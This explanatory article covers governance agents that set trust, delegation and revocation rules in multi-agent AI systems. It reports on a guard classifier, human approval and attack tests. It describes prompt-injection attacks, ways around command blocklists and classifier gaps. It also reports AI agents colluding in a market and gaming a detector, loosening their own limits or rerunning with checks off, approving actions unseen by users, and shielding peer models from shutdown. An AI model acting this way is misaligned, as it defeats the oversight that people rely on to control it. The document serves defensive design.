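# Governance agents in multi-agent systems: trust policies, revocation and override authority

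## What a governance agent does

A governance agent is the component of a multi-agent AI system that sets the rules for which agents may trust and instruct one another. It also withdraws permissions and makes the final decision when agents or rules conflict. Organisations have long used similar systems, called access control, for employees and ordinary programs. AI agents make access control harder because they hold credentials, act at machine speed and hand work to one another without a person in between.

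### Agents, delegation and a purchasing department

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, describes an AI agent as a language model wrapped in software that runs a loop of planning a step, acting through the available tools and observing the outcome. Under this definition, a system without that loop is not an agent. A multi-agent system has two or more agents that can affect what each other does or knows, whether through a message, a call from one program to another, or a shared folder that both read and write.

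*Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) formally defines a multi-agent system as M = (A, C, E, T), where A is the set of agents, C the channels between them, E a map from each agent to the capabilities it may use, and T a trust level between 0 and 1 for each agent. A governance agent mainly controls C and E, which determine who may contact whom and what each agent may do. A design can omit T, and "trust" then means only a permission, with no judgement about another agent's honesty.

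In delegation, one agent passes some of its authority to another. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) borrows the idea from contract law, where a delegator assigns a duty, a delegate performs it, and a third party, the obligee, is entitled to the performance. A human delegates authority to an AI agent, which may then pass part of it on. The grant can carry conditions, such as limiting its use to business in the EU. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes delegation, which limits how much authority is passed on, from identity, which establishes who acts on whose behalf. A token, the digital credential that an agent presents to show what it may do, can carry both. In the "on-behalf-of" pattern that *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes, the token contains separate identifiers for the user who granted the authority and the agent using it.

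A company's purchasing department might have four agents. A planning agent decides what to order, and a billing agent processes incoming invoices. Both need to confirm that a supplier is genuine and its bank details are correct, so both delegate those checks to a supplier-checking agent. The planning agent also delegates to a payment agent, which can move money. A separate governance agent sets the rules for all four, which keeps the rules in one place but creates a single point of failure.

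The company is the root of authority here, where every chain of delegation starts. The chains from the company through the planning and billing agents to the other two agents form the delegation graph. Two of these chains end at the supplier-checking agent, one through planning and one through billing. If the company withdraws the planning agent's authority, the supplier-checking agent still has legitimate work to do for billing, so something has to track the two grants separately.

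Few companies run anything like this yet. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that in mid-2026 organisations had many agents but rarely connected them deliberately. The main exception was coding tools, which start worker agents to work on parts of a task in parallel. Much of the evidence on governance agents therefore comes from prototypes and simulations.

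### Why the agents need rules on trust

The four purchasing agents could share one company credential, with each agent judging whether a request makes sense. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built a test system this way in *Delegation Without Trust*, and they consider the design common practice. The main agent received one broad credential and passed it unchanged to its helpers and tools, and the agent's own reasoning was the only check on any action. This design is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text planted in a document or web page can take over the model that reads it.

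They ran four attacks against this system, and all four succeeded. Each has a counterpart in the purchasing department. In a "confused deputy" attack, hidden text in an invoice leads the payment agent to use its valid authority to pay a criminal. In token theft, someone copies the credential and uses it from another machine. In privilege escalation, planted text gets the supplier-checking agent to call the bank, which its task doesn't require. In the last attack, an attacker already controls the supplier-checking agent, and the damage depends on how much authority that agent has.

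Dantuluri and Sundi measured that damage in a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions. Across 2,000 random delegation scenarios, a compromised helper with the shared credential could reach all 8,100 every time. When a separate program narrowed the authority at each handover, the average fell to 1.5 actions. The size of the gap depends on how large they made the environment, but the pattern carries over to a real company. The possible damage from a shared credential grows with everything the company connects, while narrow credentials limit it to what the task requires.

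They also found that three popular toolkits for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, provide no confinement of this kind by default. They tested LangGraph with a scripted agent but only read the code of the other two. None of the three claims to be an authorization system, so the finding is mostly a warning to developers who assume they include one. Both authors work for VotalAI, a company that sells governance software for agents.

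Even without an attacker, messages between agents cause confusion about who has approved what. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) models a system as separate networks for sending messages, giving approval and triggering tools. An agent with no right to approve a reimbursement or start the payment can still forward a claim that someone approved it. If the planning agent tells the payment agent that "finance has signed this off", the payment agent has received only a claim, and good wording doesn't make it better proof.

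A trust policy is a machine-readable rule that settles such cases in advance by stating which agent may contact, instruct or act for another, for what purpose and within what limits. A purchasing department's policy might allow the planning agent to instruct the payment agent to pay suppliers that have passed their check, up to $10,000 an order. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats every handover between agents as an event governed by such rules, with the minimum authority the task needs reassessed each time. Its reason is that someone who has never thought about how trust spreads can now build a chain of agents in an afternoon.

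### The four parts of an authorization system

The idea of handling such rules in a separate system dates from the 1990s. In *Decentralized Trust Management*, Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy (1996) criticized the digital certificates of the time, which tied a cryptographic key to a person's name. An application that received a signed request could find out who held the key, but every application had to build its own way of looking up what that person was allowed to do. They argued that the important question was "can we trust this public key for this purpose?"

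The PolicyMaker prototype tied keys directly to permitted actions, regardless of the signer's name or rank. A company could authorize a key to sign purchase orders of up to $500 alone, or up to $5,000 if a second authorized key countersigned. The application gave PolicyMaker the request, the credentials and the local policy, and PolicyMaker returned a yes, a no, or extra restrictions that would make the request acceptable. A policy could also, in effect, delegate trust to third parties, limit its scope, and cap how many times they could pass it on.

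PolicyMaker tied permissions to credentials rather than identity, which suits AI agents well. A company may run many short-lived copies of the same agent, and knowing which copy is asking reveals little about what it should be allowed to do. PolicyMaker was weaker at revoking authority. Each new credential could only add permissions, and the application or an outside module had to check whether a credential had been revoked.

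The standard division of labour came with XACML, a language for access rules whose first version OASIS, an industry standards body, approved in February 2003. It answered a problem of large organisations. Legal, finance and personnel departments each owned a piece of the security policy, while the mail system, the remote-access gateway and so on each enforced their own settings. Changing a rule was expensive and unreliable, and hardly anyone could see the whole. Version 3.0, which OASIS published in 2013, names four parts:

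- The policy administration point creates the policies.
- The policy decision point evaluates them and answers whether a requested action is allowed.
- The policy enforcement point is the gate in front of a tool or data store. It asks for decisions and carries them out.
- The policy information point supplies facts that a decision depends on.

A draft successor, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), drops XACML's tie to one file format and keeps the same four roles.

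Suppose the planning agent has ordered $8,000 worth of steel brackets and tells the payment agent to pay the supplier. Slightly condensed, the XACML sequence runs like this:

1. Well before the order, the finance department writes the payment policy at the administration point, which makes it available to the decision point.
2. The payment agent calls the banking tool. The enforcement point in front of the tool holds the call.
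3. A translating component, the context handler, puts the request into a standard form (who is asking, for what action, on which account) and sends it to the decision point.
4. The decision point finds that it lacks some facts, for instance whether this supplier has passed its check. The context handler fetches them from the information point.
5. The decision point evaluates the policy and returns one of four answers: permit, deny, "not applicable" if no policy covers the request, or "indeterminate" if it could not complete the evaluation.
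6. The answer may come with obligations, such as writing a log entry. The enforcement point fulfils them and then lets the payment through or blocks it. Under XACML 3.0, a gate that cannot fulfil an obligation has to refuse access.

After step 2, the payment agent has no influence on the outcome. If it has no other route to the bank, an attacker who controls it completely can only make it send bad requests. Dantuluri and Sundi say the other requirements depend on this separation, because a model that controls its own access will grant access once someone hijacks it.

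Step 4 is more vulnerable. If the information point takes its facts from the supplier-checking agent, and an attacker controls that agent, the decision point can apply the policy correctly and still approve a payment to a fraudster. A builder therefore has to ask where each fact comes from.

In these terms, a governance agent administers policies and has the final say on decisions. The gates that enforce those decisions are usually located with the tools, and the facts that inform them come from across the company. The XACML sequence ends once a gate has allowed or blocked a request, but a governance agent must also be able to revoke authority that has already been delegated down a chain and halt an agent mid-task.

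### Orchestrators, monitors and the problem of names

Many multi-agent systems already have an orchestrator, which breaks a job into pieces and assigns them to agents, as the planning agent does in the purchasing department. But assigning a payment is different from authorizing it. *Faramesh* (2026), which presents a control layer for agent actions, argues formally that orchestrators are structurally incapable of guaranteeing authorization. An orchestrator turns shared context into a plan and each agent carries out its part, but nothing compares the action with a policy at the moment of execution. This is true of orchestrators as the paper defines them, but a product could both schedule work and intercept every tool call, so a buyer has to find out whether it does intercept them.

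The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents exchange messages and tasks. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) classifies both as interoperability and orchestration mechanisms that do not evaluate risk across a series of requests. In Dantuluri and Sundi's reading, MCP's authorization specification prevents a token issued for one server from working on another, but has no mechanism for narrowing authority each time one agent delegates to the next.

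A monitor, by contrast, watches and reports. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates the difference by assigning four jobs to separate components. A planner proposes actions, a policy gate rules on them, a privileged executor carries them out, and an independent auditor examines the record. The gate can hold an action until a human approves it, and it treats a lack of response as a refusal. The auditor has no such power, but its records are stored where the agents cannot rewrite them.

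The boundary between monitoring and governing blurs once a monitor's findings have automatic consequences. In *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry*, a policy takes each observed event and returns "allow", "deny", "flag" or "quarantine", with a confidence score. Whatever its makers call it, a system that denies and quarantines is governing, while one that only flags is a monitor.

Designers use different names for the governance agent. SAGA, a security architecture for communication between agents, calls it a Provider. Dantuluri and Sundi call it a broker, and *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls it a governance service. An Internet-Draft (2026), a working document circulated through the IETF, the body behind many internet standards, calls it a Trust Domain Authority. These components do different amounts of the work. The broker issues tokens, decides whether to allow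 each tool call and revokes access, while the Trust Domain Authority sets the terms for a whole zone, including which outside identities to accept. Two designs that use the same name may differ more than two that use different names, so it is safer to compare them by which of the four parts of the work each component does.

Most of the governance agents that researchers have built are ordinary software with no plan-act-observe loop, so the word "agent" is slightly misleading. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker is about 160 lines of Python and takes 2.6 microseconds per decision on a laptop. *Governance-as-a-Service* (2025) intercepts the actions that agents propose and checks them against written policies with pattern-matching rules. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) argues that the same unpredictable component should not both propose an action and authorize it, so its final decision path needs no language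 model. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a mixed design called CAPMAS. It selects permissions based on the meaning of the task, a step that may rely on a model, and then issues cryptographic tokens that stop any later agent in the chain from widening those permissions.

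## Choosing what makes the decisions: fixed code, a language model or people

A company can have fixed code, a language model or its staff make a governance agent's decisions. Suppose the purchasing department's policy limits each order to $10,000, and the planning agent places two $9,000 orders for brackets with the same supplier in one morning. Fixed code approves both because each is under the limit. A language model might flag them as a possible $18,000 order split in two. It might also approve both because of a planted note in the supplier's quotation saying that finance has approved the split. Someone in finance could call the warehouse to ask whether it needs that many brackets, but the payment would have to wait, perhaps until the next day.

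### What fixed code misses

Fixed code gives the same answer to the same request every time. People can read it before it runs, and text in an invoice can't make it ignore a rule. But somebody has to foresee each kind of request. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, point out that sixty years of access control rest on the assumption that trusted code determines which requests a program can make. An AI agent chooses its own requests and revises its plan as it works, so rule writers can't list the requests in advance.

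Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, shows the problem on a small scale. Its users can write rules that block particular commands, and according to Anthropic's documentation, the program enforces these rules whatever the model decides. But a rule against commands that begin with "git push", which sends code to a shared server, doesn't match "git -C . push", which does the same thing. Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the usual form of a command and is not a security boundary. For a security boundary, it recommends restricting which files and network addresses the program can reach, since those limits don't depend on how a command is written. Similarly, in the purchasing department, a rule about the wording of a payment instruction would be weak, while a rule about the amount and the account number, checked at the bank's gate, would be much harder to get around.

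Fixed code also shifts much of the work to the people who write the rules. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 research systems that let users set permissions for agents. Twelve can leave the decision to fixed code or to the user, and eleven base their rules on formal methods such as type systems or logic. None does both while requiring little effort from the user. None of the 21 has a proof that its enforcement code does what the rules require, although that code is a small part of an agent and would be a sensible place to start with such proofs.

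### Deciding outside the model

The argument for fixed code is mainly about attackers. Dantuluri and Sundi ask builders to assume that an attacker controls everything an agent's model writes. A system meets their standard if that agent can't exceed the authority it received, can't use a stolen credential from another machine, and leaves a record that traces each action to whoever granted the authority. They derive eight requirements from this, including short-lived credentials and revocation that reaches the gates promptly. The requirement they call the crux is that infrastructure outside the model must make the authorization decisions. If the model made them, anyone who could manipulate the payment agent through an invoice could also get the payment authorized.

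Their broker blocked all four of the attacks that had succeeded against the shared-credential system. They then attacked the broker in eleven ways, for example by stripping a restriction from a token or using a token whose parent they had revoked, and none worked. It also rejected all 200,000 forged or altered tokens. The same broker limited a compromised helper to 1.5 actions on average instead of 8,100. Of the four frameworks they examined, only MCP's authorization specification partly meets the requirement to make decisions outside the model, because its servers validate tokens themselves.

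The 200,000 rejected tokens are weak evidence of the broker's security, since any correct use of cryptographic signatures should reject random forgeries. In another test, an attacker who could pass as the victim's machine used a stolen token successfully, so the broker is only as reliable as the system that identifies machines. Dantuluri and Sundi have not yet tested the broker with a live model. They also have a commercial interest in the result, because their company's product, LLM Shield, applies the same principles. That interest does not weaken the requirement itself, which rests on the argument about attackers.

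Even a perfect broker only keeps an agent within its permissions. It would allow the two $9,000 orders, because the planning agent has permission to place each of them.

### Rules in a prompt and rules with penalties

An easier approach is to write the rules into the agents' instructions and rely on the agents to follow them. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared this with enforced rules in a simulated market with two products and two firms, each run by a language model. In each of many rounds, the firms chose how much of each product to make, and the price of a product fell as total output rose. Economists call this Cournot competition. The firms could raise their profits by dividing the market, with each specialising in a different product. Earlier research had found that language models drift into this arrangement without being told to collude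 and without exchanging messages.

The team ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules beyond making a profit. In the second, the prompt banned collusion. In the third, fixed code enforced the ban. A detector compared each firm's specialisation and market share with preset thresholds, and a controller gave offenders a warning, then a fine, then a suspension. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 100%, and firms could earn back their good standing. Each firm received a notice of its status every round. The team graded every run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far specialisation and concentration exceeded the level expected under ordinary competition.

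| | No rules | Ban in the prompt | Ban with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The written ban made little difference. When GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, the mean tier rose from 2.93 without rules to 3.60 with the ban. Penalties lowered the mean tier in all six combinations of models tested.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the difference with a condition for deterrence, pS ≥ Δπ, where Δπ is the extra profit from colluding in a round, p is the probability that the evidence triggers a penalty, and S is the expected cost of that penalty. If collusion earns a firm an extra $300 and the evidence triggers a penalty half the time, the penalty has to cost at least $600. A ban in a prompt carries no penalty, so S is zero and a firm that cares only about profit has no reason to comply.

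One weakness of the experiment is that the detector based fines on specialisation and concentration, and the team graded the runs on the same two measures. Firms could therefore improve their grade by avoiding whatever triggered fines, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds invite this kind of gaming. The models were also small ones from 2025, and stronger models might obey a written ban more reliably or evade the detector more skilfully.

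Penalties suit a different problem from the broker's. No gate could have stopped the collusion at a single step, because every production decision was legal and only the pattern over several rounds revealed it. The controller had to act in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines, so it mostly corrected collusion after it had begun. That would be too late for a payment to a criminal, and an agent under an attacker's control has no reason to avoid fines. A company should use gates to block the forbidden actions they can detect, and keep penalties or later restrictions for harmful patterns.

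### A language model as the judge

Some builders add a second model to review the first one's proposed actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such model, a classifier that checks risky actions before they run. The classifier originally received only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and it removes the contents of files and web pages because attackers plant instructions there. In tests, the classifier was worse at catching overreach when it had this text.

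The review has two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and adding the slower stage cut this to 0.4%. But in 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, adding the slower stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved. In one case, it treated a general request to clean up some work as permission to overwrite the shared copy. A model in the purchasing department could make the same mistake if it treated "we're short of brackets" as approval for an $18,000 order.

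Delegation makes consent harder to judge. When a main agent hands a task to a helper, the main agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so the task looks fully authorized from inside the helper. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the main agent delegates, while the system can still distinguish the agent's choice from the user's request. The classifier checks again when the helper finishes, but then only attaches a warning to the results.

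Outside tests have had mixed results. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the safety organisation Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and that the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models with no reviewer, so the test is weak evidence of what the classifier adds.

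A classifier that relies on the conversation can also lose a user's instructions. If a user tells Claude Code not to deploy anything before a review, the classifier reads that limit from the conversation each time. The limit can disappear when the program condenses a long conversation to save space. In its documentation, Anthropic tells users who need a firm guarantee to write a blocking rule, so that fixed code makes the decision.

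Models are also slower than code. A full check by the guard model in Dantuluri and Sundi's commercial product takes about 190 milliseconds, roughly 70,000 times as long as a decision by their broker. This delay hardly matters for a payment, but it may limit which actions the model can review in a system that checks thousands of small ones a minute.

### How well people review

People can find out information that no software in the system has, and a company can hold them responsible for a decision. But they are slow, and their decisions get worse with repetition. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the permission requests they receive. To find out whether users read these requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.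 Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic sells the product that came out ahead, and the testers worked in an environment built for the study, where mistakes could not damage their own projects. People guarding their own company's bank account would probably do better. But these limitations do not easily explain the decline over a session, and Michael and Roesner cite earlier research on privacy fatigue that found the same pattern, with tired users ignoring warnings and granting too much.

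The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task. This may partly reflect taste, since a user can dislike a safe plan. The rate is also consistent with people paying more attention to an occasional decision presented with context than to the hundredth request of the day. Despite its own figures, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

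Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that most either asked for approval constantly or left the decision to a model that the user could barely control. When the Claude chatbot was set to "Needs approval", a model sometimes approved an action without telling the user. A company that relies on human approval should test whether a person gives it.

### What a model can add

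The best evidence for giving a model a role in governance concerns carelessness rather than attacks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 a patient. Meeting both goals was impossible on the data provided, so the agents had to choose which one to sacrifice. Each team had a manager and eight programmers.

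Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents' programs did. Group chats partly helped some models, and having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. Either measure alone also made teams safer, but less consistently. On a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, the combination again worked best, though with one of the five models it closed only part of the gap.

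Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it harmed patients, or fix the harm once they had noticed it. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the models, but the difference shrank to 4 points after accounting for these three behaviours. The specification hardly changed the behaviours and seems to have worked by making the programmers more cautious. Another model labelled the behaviours and had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its labels. The researchers tested only Claude models.

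The lesson for a governance agent is that someone has to be responsible for the safety of the whole system. Each purchasing agent can stay within its permissions while the department pays twice for the same brackets. A model can watch for such problems even when no rule describes them. The experiment provides no evidence for letting the model grant permissions, because the safety lead's power was to repair the team's work.

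*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports 2026 tests in which models sometimes protected other models from shutdown without being instructed to. This is evidence against relying on a model to flag faulty agents, so a company that uses one also needs other ways to detect faults, such as fixed spending thresholds and reports from suppliers.

### Dividing the work

These results point to a division of labour. A model can draft rules and flag unusual cases, people approve changes to the rules, and fixed code decides on each request and enforces the answer. In the purchasing department, the two $9,000 orders might go like this:

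1. The decision point permits both orders, because each is within the limit.
2. A reviewing model notices the resemblance and flags the second order. Under a rule that people approved earlier, a flag makes the gate hold the payment.
3. Someone in finance checks with the warehouse and releases or cancels the payment.
4. The model drafts a new rule that caps the total a supplier can receive in one day.
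5. A finance manager tests the draft against last month's orders, corrects it and approves it.
6. From then on the decision point applies the daily cap without consulting the model.

In step 2, the model can make the system stricter but never more permissive. An attacker who takes over the reviewing model can hold up legitimate payments or stop it from flagging bad ones, but can't authorize a payment that the rules forbid. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* similarly recommends that context inform a decision without granting authority. A supplier's note about the split order and the model's opinion of it are both context, so neither should grant authority.

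Other designs give the model more power. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) describes a gateway that sorts requests by action type, data sensitivity and risk, then sends some to fixed rules and others to an engine that interprets context. The system then doesn't have to refuse every request the rules don't cover. That benefit may justify an occasional wrong approval when the action is reversible, such as saving a draft order. For payments, the 17% miss rate of Claude Code's classifier is a reason to let code or a person make the final decision.

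People then make far fewer decisions, each with more context, and they seem to do that sort of work better. In *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the team that runs each tool writes, reviews and approves its rules in Git, a system that records every change to a file. The people who understand payments would then own the bank connection's rules, and the riskiest actions would need approval from several parties.

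Under this arrangement, a legitimate request that no rule covers has to wait for a person, and a model that flags too much will recreate the fatigue the design is meant to avoid. Reviewers may also approve long drafts with as little scrutiny as they give commands. Short drafts, with examples of what each change would newly allow, should make that less likely.

### Keeping agents away from their own rules

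A $10,000 limit does not constrain the planning agent if the agent can edit the file that contains the limit. Even an agent with no malicious intent may change the limit to finish an urgent order, just as coding agents sometimes retry a failed deployment with the safety check switched off.

An attacker who plants text for an agent to read gains more by getting the agent to extend itself than by causing one bad payment, which does damage only once. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that an extension, such as a newly installed plugin, widens what the agent can do for the rest of the session. The paper suggests tying an agent's credentials to a cryptographic fingerprint of its instructions, model, tools and memory, so that any change would void the credentials until someone authorized the agent again. This is difficult because the configuration includes ordinary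 language, and a useful fingerprint has to separate changes that matter from those that don't.

Separating the author of a rule from its approver closes part of the gap. *ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing the documents that agents rely on, has a governed mode in which authors can't publish versions they wrote. Every program changes a document's status through the interface that runs this check, so an altered app can't skip it.

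Requiring one party to propose a change and another to approve it is not enough if both are agents. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* warns that agents able to approve one another's requests can end up with self-approval. For example, the planning agent could draft a higher limit and persuade the billing agent to approve it, and the log would still list two parties. The approver should therefore be a person whom the agents cannot instruct or impersonate.

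Agents can also change their rules indirectly, and Claude Code's default restrictions cover several ways of doing so. The classifier is supposed to block an agent from typing into its own control interface, approving its own code changes, or starting another agent with the checks turned off. Changes to protected settings files go to the classifier even when a user's rule would allow them. However, a classifier that misses some dangerous actions will miss some of these too. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* offers firmer protection by keeping the policies in a separate system that agents cannot modify. The purchasing agents would receive decisions from that system and could request new rules from it, but their credentials would not let them write to it. The model that drafts the rules needs the same restriction, because some of them will apply to the model itself.

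## Writing the trust policies

A trust policy has to be specific enough for a program to apply it without guessing. Many agent systems lack policies this precise. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes current agents as having either full access to a tool or none. A user who wants an agent to add one event to a calendar has to let it read and change every other event too. In the purchasing department, the equivalent would be giving the payment agent access to the whole bank account.

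### What a policy has to state

A usable policy specifies who may take which action, towards whom, for what purpose, within what limits and until when, and who may change the rule. The example below, for the payment agent, adapts a banking policy from *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), written for a system that checks every tool call an agent makes. It also includes a daily cap of the kind that finance approved after the two $9,000 orders.

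| Element | Policy for the payment agent |
|---|---|
| Who | The planning agent, acting for the company |
| Towards whom | The payment agent, which alone may call the banking tool |
| Action | Order a transfer from the purchasing account to a supplier |
| Purpose | Pay for a purchase order, identified by its number |
| Limits | $10,000 per order and $15,000 per supplier per day. The supplier must have passed its check, and the account number must match finance's supplier register. |
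| Expiry | Each permission covers one transfer and lasts 30 seconds. The policy lapses after a year unless finance renews it. |
| Changes | A finance manager must approve any change. Agents can suggest changes but can't approve or publish them. |

Suppose the planning agent requests an $8,000 payment for steel brackets. The request includes a valid order number, the supplier has passed its check, the amount is under both limits, and the account number matches the register. The decision point permits the transfer and issues a token valid for one payment within 30 seconds.

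That afternoon, the same supplier sends a $6,000 invoice for a second order, with a note that its bank details have changed. The planning agent passes on the new account number. The order is genuine, the amount is under $10,000, and the day's total would be $14,000. But the new account number appears only in the invoice, so the decision point rejects the request. If finance phones the supplier and confirms the change, someone updates the register and the same request succeeds.

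Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao call this last check argument provenance. The policy's author marks which sources to trust and which details, such as a payment's recipient, need support from a trusted source. The check is only as reliable as those sources, so the supplier-checking agent shouldn't be able to edit the register.

The stated purpose offers less protection because the model supplies it, so a hijacked payment agent can pick any purpose on the permitted list. Stating a purpose stops the agent from reusing a token for something else, but it is not evidence of honest intent. The order number is more useful because the decision point can look it up.

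Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested their system on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with planted attacks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 33% to zero with GPT-5.4, and from 46% to 5% with the older GPT-4o. Some of the remaining attacks used details or data fields that the people who wrote the policy had forgotten to mark. The share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed also fell, by 7 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and 3 with GPT-4o. The test did not include attackers who adapt their methods to the policies, as real ones would.

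People wrote those policies in advance, from descriptions of the tools and tasks. Another system, Progent, has the model write a policy when each task starts. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's comparison, the two systems stopped about the same share of attacks, but agents under attack completed 75% of their tasks with the prewritten policies and 60% with Progent's. The generated policies often permitted only the values the model had anticipated, so they blocked legitimate requests that used others. This is another reason to have people correct a model's draft before it takes effect.

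Policies can also cover the route a request takes. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes rules that match a path through several agents and tools and return "allow", "deny" or "ask". A purchasing rule could refer the decision to a person whenever a payment instruction has passed through an agent that reads outside email.

The rule about changes can be stricter for loosening a policy than for tightening it. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Progent requires approval before a policy expands during a task. A company could do the same with its standing policies, so that anyone on duty can lower the $10,000 limit at once but raising it requires a finance manager's approval.

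### How SAGA divides the decisions

The payment policy assumes that one company owns all the agents. When agents belong to different people, each owner wants a say in who can reach theirs. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, designed a system in which owners write the contact rules and a central Provider applies them. If a supplier's sales agent wanted to reach the planning agent, it would work like this:

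1. A purchasing manager registers with the Provider, which uses an outside identity service to confirm that the manager is a person. An agent can't register itself or another agent.
2. The manager registers the planning agent by submitting its network address, public keys and contact policy. The manager also uploads a batch of one-time keys, each of which another agent can use once to open contact.
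3. The sales agent asks the Provider for access to the planning agent. The Provider checks the contact policy, hands over a single one-time key and reduces the sales agent's allowance by one.
4. The sales agent connects directly to the planning agent and presents the key. The two agents verify each other's certificates and use their keys to compute a shared secret.
5. The planning agent creates an access token and encrypts it with the shared secret. The token contains an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and the sales agent's public key, so no other agent can present it as its own.
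6. The sales agent attaches the token to every request, and the planning agent checks it each time. When the token expires or reaches its limit, the sales agent has to return to the Provider for another one-time key.

A contact policy is a list of rules, each pairing a pattern with an allowance of one-time keys. In one example, Alice's calendar agent gets 15 keys, any calendar agent at her company gets 10, and any agent at the company gets 25. Alice's calendar agent matches all three rules, but the most specific one applies, so it gets 15. An allowance of −1 blocks an agent, and an agent that matches no rule gets no keys.

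The owner therefore decides who may make contact, how many keys to issue and how long tokens last. Owners can deactivate only their own agents. The Provider confirms identities, applies the contact policies and counts the keys. It can see who asks to contact whom, but it doesn't carry the agents' messages. Owners still have to trust it to apply their policies correctly, and an attacker who controlled it could ignore those policies.

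Syros and colleagues tried eight attacks, and the system blocked seven outright. In the eighth, the attacker held a valid token and could use it until it expired or reached its request limit. The protocol added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between 28 seconds and six minutes, such as scheduling a meeting or filing an expense report.

But SAGA's tokens don't specify what the sales agent may ask for. A contact policy can keep strangers away from the planning agent, but a permitted supplier could still ask it to approve an inflated order. The purchasing department would need a contact policy to control who can reach its agents, and something like the payment policy to control what those agents may then do.

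### Permissions that change with conduct

The payment policy's decisions don't depend on the agent's past behavior. Some designers instead keep a trust score for each agent, which falls when the agent breaks rules and recovers when it follows them.

*Governance-as-a-Service* calls its score the Trust Factor. The version in its appendix is:

TF = 1 − (αC + βW + γM + δS) / n

Here n is the number of actions the agent has taken. C counts violations of hard rules, W counts violations that merit a warning, and M counts departures from good practice. S adds up the severity of the violations, with recent ones counting more. The weights α, β, γ and δ set how much each part matters. For financial trading, the paper recommends 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6.

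Unlike the appendix formula, the formula in the main text doesn't divide the severity total by the number of actions. If a trading agent makes 99 clean trades and then breaks a hard rule with a severity of 0.9, its score falls from 1 to 0.986 under the appendix formula, but from 1.5 to 0.95 under the main formula with the same weights. A builder who copies a threshold from one version into the other could end up with a score that never restricts any agent. The appendix formula also makes each violation count for less as the clean record grows, which is the opposite of what is needed for an agent that can move money.

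In tests of the system, language models wrote essays and traded shares. In the trading simulation, the system blocked 33 of 42 proposed trades, all for exceeding a fixed limit on the size of a holding. Although most trades broke this limit, the average Trust Factor was 0.67, only slightly below the 0.73 that agents averaged with no enforcement. In a separate comparison, the system caught 90% of harmful actions, against 85% for OpenAI's moderation service and 70% for a keyword filter. The paper credits the Trust Factor with part of this lead but didn't test the same rules without it.

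A single number can also hide a specific weakness. An agent may be polite, cooperative and badly wrong about the facts. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, therefore score five components separately: factual reliability, behaviour, keeping to an assigned role, social accountability and compliance with institutional rules. The system grants a capability c only when both of these conditions hold:

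- overall trust ≥ θ(c)
- trust in component k ≥ θ(c, k), for every component k that the capability requires

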